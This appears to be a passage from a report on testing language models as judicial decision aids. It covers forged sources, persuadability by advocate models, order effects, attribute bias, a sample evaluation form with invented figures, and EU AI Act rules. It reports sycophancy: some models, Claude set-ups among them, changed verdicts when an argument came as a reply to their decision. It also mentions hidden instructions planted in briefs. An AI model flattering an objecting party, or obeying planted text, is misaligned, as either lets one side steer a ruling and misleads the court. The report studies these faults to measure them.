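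It is also debatable how much models should be expected to resist false documents. Molfetta and colleagues intended the questions to be impossible to settle without the documents, and a lawyer who received a convincing forgery of an obscure regulation would probably get the answer wrong too. GPT-OSS 20B's result is harder to excuse when they altered only a fifth of the text. It scored 35.7%, well below the 53.9% it scored with no sources, although most of the genuine text was still there to contradict the false part.

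The same test in medicine produced a different ranking. When the sources were altered, the two GPT-OSS models answered 51.5% and 54.8% of medical examination questions correctly, while the other five scored between 11% and 19%. In law, the GPT-OSS models had the two lowest scores. A model that resists false sources in one subject may therefore not resist them in another.

### When a judge should change its mind

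Legitimate argument is different because a judge should sometimes be swayed by it. The right to be heard means little if nothing a party says can change the result. A lawyer may also raise a point that the judge would have missed, such as an exception to a statute. But if a judge always sides with the more skilful lawyer, the outcome depends on who can afford the better one. Suttle and Lillis therefore don't propose how persuadable a judge should be.

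They measure it by how far the winning rate of one advocate model departs from 50% when it argues against another:

persuadability = |wins of the first advocate − wins of the second| / (2 × number of trials).

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. With sides assigned at random, the merits should favour neither advocate. Across all pairs of advocates, average persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in each pair won 58% to 70% of cases on average. (The paper's text gives 71% for the upper figure, but its table gives 70%.)

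These values are averages of absolute differences, so chance makes them somewhat too high. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04. The statistical tests still show that every model was persuadable to some extent.

A low score can mean either that a model judges independently or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. The model saw this argument either with the case alone or as a reply to its earlier decision. In a further test, they reversed the order of the two sides.

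| Model | Average win rate of stronger advocates | Verdict changed by reversing the order | Changed by a one-sided argument | Changed by the same argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the later tests) | 61.0% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
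| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 68.5% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 69.5% | 26% | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5 nano was the hardest model to sway in the first test, but it seems to have been unable to weigh two arguments against each other. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and a single one-sided argument usually swayed it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were nearly as hard to sway in the first test and also kept their verdicts when given a one-sided argument.

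Larger models were steadier when given one-sided arguments, which changed the verdict in 7% to 19% of trials for the six set-ups of large proprietary models and in 29% to 93% for the other 14. But size is only a rough proxy for accuracy, and the 15 appeals have no reference judgment to measure accuracy against because real judges disagreed on all of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its decision as when it was in the case file, and the other Claude set-ups showed the same pattern. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This matters for any court that shows a draft decision to one party and invites objections, because an objection may change the model's verdict even if the same argument in the case file did not.

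### Legal content and style

It would be less worrying if the stronger advocates won because they made better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against itself, with one side given a summary of the arguments from the real case. Across two advocates and four judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one comparison was statistically significant on its own, and the eight aren't independent because they share advocates and cases. The content of the arguments seems to matter, but the experiment can't show how much of the stronger advocates' success it explains.

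Other results suggest that models also respond to features that lawyers value less. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates and the models rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are a weak standard.

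The number of arguments also affected the models differently. In 55% to 59% of trials, the Qwen models sided with the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 43% to 45%. Padding a brief with extra arguments might therefore help a lawyer when a Qwen model is the judge but hurt when Gemini 3 Pro is.

### The order of arguments and evidence

Reversing the order of two arguments changes neither the facts nor the law. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had a substantial effect, because reversing it changed more verdicts than they would expect from the models' instability without arguments. For some models, their comparison understates run-to-run variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92% of runs without arguments, so two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the unusual answers were spread across the appeals. Reversing the order changed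 11% of its verdicts, which chance alone could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97% of runs without arguments, so two runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, which probably reflects a real effect of order.

Bessis and colleagues tested how the order of evidence affected judgments of guilt in six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, in 720 trials per model for each prompt. In about half of the trials, the model also had to give an interim rating after the first passage. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first.

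| Who decided | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| People, including judges and lawyers | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, but two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend. The study doesn't score the ratings against a correct answer, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 was also more accurate. Asking for an interim rating more than doubled the effect of order for both GPT-5.2 and people. A court that asks for a provisional view before hearing both sides could therefore make the final decision less steady.

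The researchers then tried three changes to the instructions, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the case. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not significantly change GPT-5.2's. Telling it to be ready to justify its rating increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. The researchers did not test prompts that made the model write out its reasoning, so longer deliberation might work better.

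### Different attributes, different rankings

A model can be steady against one irrelevant attribute and not another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* varied four attributes and compared the effects with those in earlier research on people:

- whether a student was the victim of minor harm, measured by ratings of her moral character on a nine-point scale
- whether a company that discriminated against employees was prestigious, measured by the compensation
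- whether an embezzler was a doctor or a receptionist, measured by the prison sentence
- whether an expert witness came from Ohio State or Yale, measured by the likelihood of a death sentence on a ten-point scale.

| Model | Victim | Prestigious company | Doctor | Ohio State expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | +0.9 points | 2.0 times | +0.2 years | +0.3 points |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | +1.4 points | 1.6 times | −0.1 years | +0.6 points |
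| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.5 points | 2.1 times | +1.1 years | +0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.9 points | 3.1 times | −0.3 years | +0.1 points |
| People | +0.5 points | 3.0 times | +0.7 years | +1.5 points |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no valid answers about the embezzler or the expert. Among the other four, DeepSeek responded least to victimhood and most to occupation. Gemini responded most to victimhood and the company's prestige, but least to the expert's university. An evaluator who tested only one attribute could have ranked almost any of these models as the most or least steady.

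Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because the averages come from only ten valid answers to each version of a single case. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Its ten awards against the ordinary company averaged $24.3 million, or $243 million in total, so the $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company. Without that award, Gemini's ratio falls from 3.1 to about 1.9, close to those of ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek.

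Company prestige and occupation may also be partly relevant. If a case doesn't state what the employees earned, the company's prestige may suggest higher salaries and therefore larger losses. A court could punish a doctor more severely for abusing patients' trust. If so, part of the response to prestige or occupation would be legitimate, and the model whose decisions changed least would not necessarily be the best judge.

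## Deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a legal task

No model in these experiments was best on every measure, so a court has to decide which faults it can tolerate in a particular task. To do that, it needs separate test results for each fault.

### A one-page report form

The form first lists the task, the model version, the full prompt and settings, the source of the reference judgments, and the number of cases and runs, followed by the results. The results below are invented and cover two models on 200 wage disputes, with five runs of every version. Model F awards about 15% too much regardless of what the file contains. Model G is accurate on average, but its awards change easily with context. All figures except responsiveness are percentages of the correct award, and each ± gives a 95% interval.

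| Entry | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error, direction (mean signed error) | +15.0 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
| Baseline error, size (mean absolute error) | 15.0 ± 0.3 | 4.0 ± 0.5 |
| Baseline error, spread between disputes (standard deviation) | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.6 |
| Run-to-run variation (standard deviation) | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 6.0 ± 0.3 |
| Context shift, comments for the worker | +1.0 ± 0.3 | +12.0 ± 0.8 |
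| Context shift, comments for the employer | −1.0 ± 0.3 | −12.0 ± 0.8 |
| Context shift, size with comments (mean absolute shift) | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 12.0 ± 0.5 |
| Context shift, worst context (the worker's tearful statement) | +2.0 ± 0.3 | +19.0 ± 0.8 |
| Responsiveness (share of the required change) | 115% ± 2 | 98% ± 3 |
| Results by group (baseline error for women minus men) | +0.3 ± 0.7 | +0.9 ± 1.6 |

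The responsiveness figures come from cutting the overtime hours by a fifth. F's figure is above 100% because its award is 15% too high and so also falls by 15% more than it should.

When several contexts are tested, the worst one usually looks a little worse than it is, because chance partly determines which one comes out worst. The evaluator should rerun that context on new disputes and report the second result.

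If a model reads the parties' briefs, its evaluation should also measure how much a better advocate changes the outcome. Suttle and Lillis argue that evaluators should measure and disclose this for any AI legal decision tool, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*. Better advocacy should have some effect, since a judge should be open to persuasion.

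### Why a single score hides faults

If a court gave each model 100 points and deducted the sizes of its baseline error and its context shift with comments, F (100 − 15 − 1) and G (100 − 4 − 12) would both score 84. But on a claim worth 50,000 yuan, F would make every employer pay about 7,500 yuan too much, while G's award would depend on which side has more support online.

Different weights would break the tie, but they would still let an improvement in one property make up for a decline in the other. If a change eliminated G's baseline error but raised its context shift from 12% to 15%, G's score would rise to 85 even though it would be easier to sway. Setting separate limits for baseline error and context shift prevents this.

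### Three uses for the two models

The first possible use is calculating arrears from time sheets and a contract. The court can keep comments and emotional statements out of the prompt, so G's context shift hardly matters. Without correction, G is the better choice because its typical error on a 50,000-yuan claim is 2,000 yuan, compared with 7,500 for F. Dividing F's awards by 1.15 reduces its typical error to about 700 yuan, but even that is too much for a calculation with one right answer. It would be safer to have the model extract the hours and rates, a clerk check them, and an ordinary program do the arithmetic.

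F is better than G for drafting decisions that a judge will review, once the court has corrected F's awards. The court should correct them before the judge sees the draft, since an inflated figure might influence the judge even with a warning attached. G's errors are harder for a judge to catch because the judge reads the same tearful statement that G was given. If the statement raises G's award and also moves the judge, the inflated award will seem reasonable.

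As tested, neither model is fit to decide cases alone. On identical claims, G would award a worker about 56,000 yuan when the public supports the worker and about 44,000 when it supports the employer. F with corrected awards comes much closer to being acceptable. But a system that works without a judge will also have to handle forged time sheets, late claims and other problems that these 200 disputes may not contain. The court would need test results for those problems, and a way for either party to get a human decision.

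### Setting the limits

The court should set its limits before the test and compare them with the unfavourable end of each interval, not with the estimate. Suppose it allows a gap of 2 points between women and men. F passes because its gap is unlikely to be more than 1.0 point. G's estimated gap of 0.9 points is not statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 2.5 points, so G hasn't passed and the evaluator needs to test it on more disputes.

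Rare but serious errors need their own limit. Even if none of the 200 disputes produces an award more than twice the correct amount, the true rate of such awards could still be about 1.5%, because an error that occurs in 1.5% of disputes has a 5% chance of not appearing in 200. At that rate, a court that decides 10,000 disputes a year could make 150 of these awards.

The limit for context shift is more controversial. One position is that it should be zero, because if the law excludes public anger, any change in the award due to that anger is unlawful. It is no excuse that human judges have the same weakness. A model's weakness may also be easier to exploit, since a lawyer can try hundreds of versions of a statement on the same model before filing the most effective one. If many courts use that model, they all share the weakness.

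The opposing view is that a model only needs to be as steady as human judges, because a judge will decide the case if the model doesn't. If sympathy moves judges' awards by 10% and a model's by 3%, rejecting the model because sympathy affects it at all exposes the parties to more of that influence.

The human standard is difficult to apply because so few experiments have measured it. The 45-point effect of sympathy in the war crimes appeal has a 95% interval from about 15 to 74 points, and there was no such effect in the car accident case. A model whose verdicts moved by 20 points could pass or fail depending on which experiment the court used.

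If a model decides cases alone, the better target is no shift in its decisions between the neutral and pressure versions, with a small tolerance because no finite test can prove that a shift is exactly zero. If it drafts decisions for judges, a human comparison is more useful, but it should be between judges who receive the draft and judges who don't. An evaluator could randomly assign judges to work with or without the draft, give both groups the same neutral and pressure versions, and measure whether the draft makes their final awards more accurate and less sensitive to pressure.

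Meeting these limits may not make the model acceptable to the public or the legal profession. In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) argue from a collection of surveys that acceptance depends on the task and that consistency alone doesn't give a model legitimacy. In one survey, 79% of lawyers used language models, while in another, 83% of professionals thought it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice. Because the first figure measures use and the second measures approval, comparing them gives only weak evidence that acceptance falls as a model gets closer to making the decision.

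### Matching repairs to faults

Calibration suits F because F's error is nearly the same in every dispute. The evaluator can estimate the correction on 100 disputes, apply it to the other 100, and check that the remaining error averages about zero. Small and large claims need separate checks because a 15% excess and a fixed excess of 7,500 yuan are the same on a 50,000-yuan claim, but on a 5,000-yuan claim 15% is only 750 yuan.

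Filtering out irrelevant material can reduce G's context shift, but the filter may also remove evidence. "I missed my daughter's birthday because he kept me at work until midnight" is both an appeal for sympathy and evidence of overtime. To test a filter, the evaluator can put known relevant facts in emotional passages and count how many the filter keeps. Responsiveness should also be the same with and without the filter. If a language model does the filtering, emotional wording may affect what it removes, so the test should also include equally relevant facts in neutral wording.

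Averaging several runs would reduce G's run-to-run variation but not its context shift. The evaluator can check this reduction by calculating several of these averages for the same dispute and measuring how much they differ.

An instruction to ignore public opinion may do nothing, or may introduce a new error. Bessis and colleagues found that one instruction nearly doubled the effect of evidence order on GPT-5.2. Testing an instruction takes four versions of each case, with and without the instruction in both the neutral and the pressure condition. Suppose G's average awards on a 50,000-yuan claim are:

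| Prompt | Neutral award | Award with comments for the worker | Context shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 50,000 | 56,000 | +6,000 |
| With the instruction | 46,000 | 47,000 | +1,000 |

The instruction removes most of the context shift, but it makes the neutral award 4,000 yuan too low. An evaluator who measured only the shift would call the repair a success. The evaluator should therefore fill in the whole form again after any repair, with disputes that were not used to design it.

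### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61 gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons for this classification.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives systems that draft judgments, small-claims decisions or payment orders as examples of high-risk systems. Transcribing a hearing falls outside the category, and a tool that only improves the style of a judge's finished draft is exempt. The examples don't include a calculator for unpaid wages. It would probably be high-risk if it read the file and worked out what the employer owes, because it would be applying the law to the facts, but probably not if it only multiplied figures entered by a clerk.

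The Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate properties. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. The article sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness.

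Baseline error clearly belongs under accuracy. Run-to-run variation fits the reference to inconsistencies in paragraph 4, but context shift is harder to place. A worker's tearful statement is a normal part of a case, not a fault in the system or its surroundings, so a provider could argue that paragraph 4 doesn't require a test for its influence. Hidden instructions in a brief fit better under paragraph 5, which covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's output. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

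A declaration of accuracy alone could mislead a court. G's provider could truthfully declare an average error of zero on neutral cases without mentioning the 12% context shift. A record that the provider had tested robustness would not be enough either, because the court needs the results themselves. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist has separate yes-or-no items for documented accuracy and completed robustness tests, and both F and G could get a "yes" on each.

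These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

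### The state of the technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specifications. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements unless they can prove otherwise, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on ten subjects, listing accuracy and robustness separately.

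In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard published in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, so following it doesn't show that a 15% over-award or a 12% context shift is acceptable. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards on risk management, bias and human oversight as still under development in July.

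The standards bodies have recently separated accuracy from robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project page from 2025, describes a single document covering both. DIN now has separate pages for an accuracy project and a robustness project, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. In May 2026, a logging standard in the same series reached the enquiry stage, when national members and others can comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 2027 as the publication date for that standard. The accuracy and robustness standards may therefore arrive only shortly before the requirements apply, or even later.

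CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that could speed up AI standards. A standard can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft accuracy standard as not specific to any sector. Even the finished standard is therefore unlikely to settle how much error a court should accept in a wage dispute. Courts will probably still have to choose their own reference judgments, pressure conditions and limits.

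### Retesting after a change

A new model version, a reworded prompt, a different filter or a change in how the system retrieves statutes can make old test results unreliable. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant design change under the 2026 amendment. It is less clear whether rewording the prompt would, but a court should retest after either, because both can change the awards.

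A correction can cause new errors if it isn't revised when the model improves. Suppose an update reduces F's over-award from 15% to 5%, but the court continues to divide every award by 1.15. On a 50,000-yuan claim, F now awards 52,500 yuan, and the correction reduces this to about 45,700, so the worker receives about 9% too little.

Providers may also update a model without changing its name. To catch this, the court can rerun a fixed set of disputes every month in the neutral and pressure conditions. For F, running 50 disputes five times each would estimate the average baseline error to within about 0.7 percentage points, so a change of 10 points would be obvious. The court should keep other disputes in reserve for testing new prompts.
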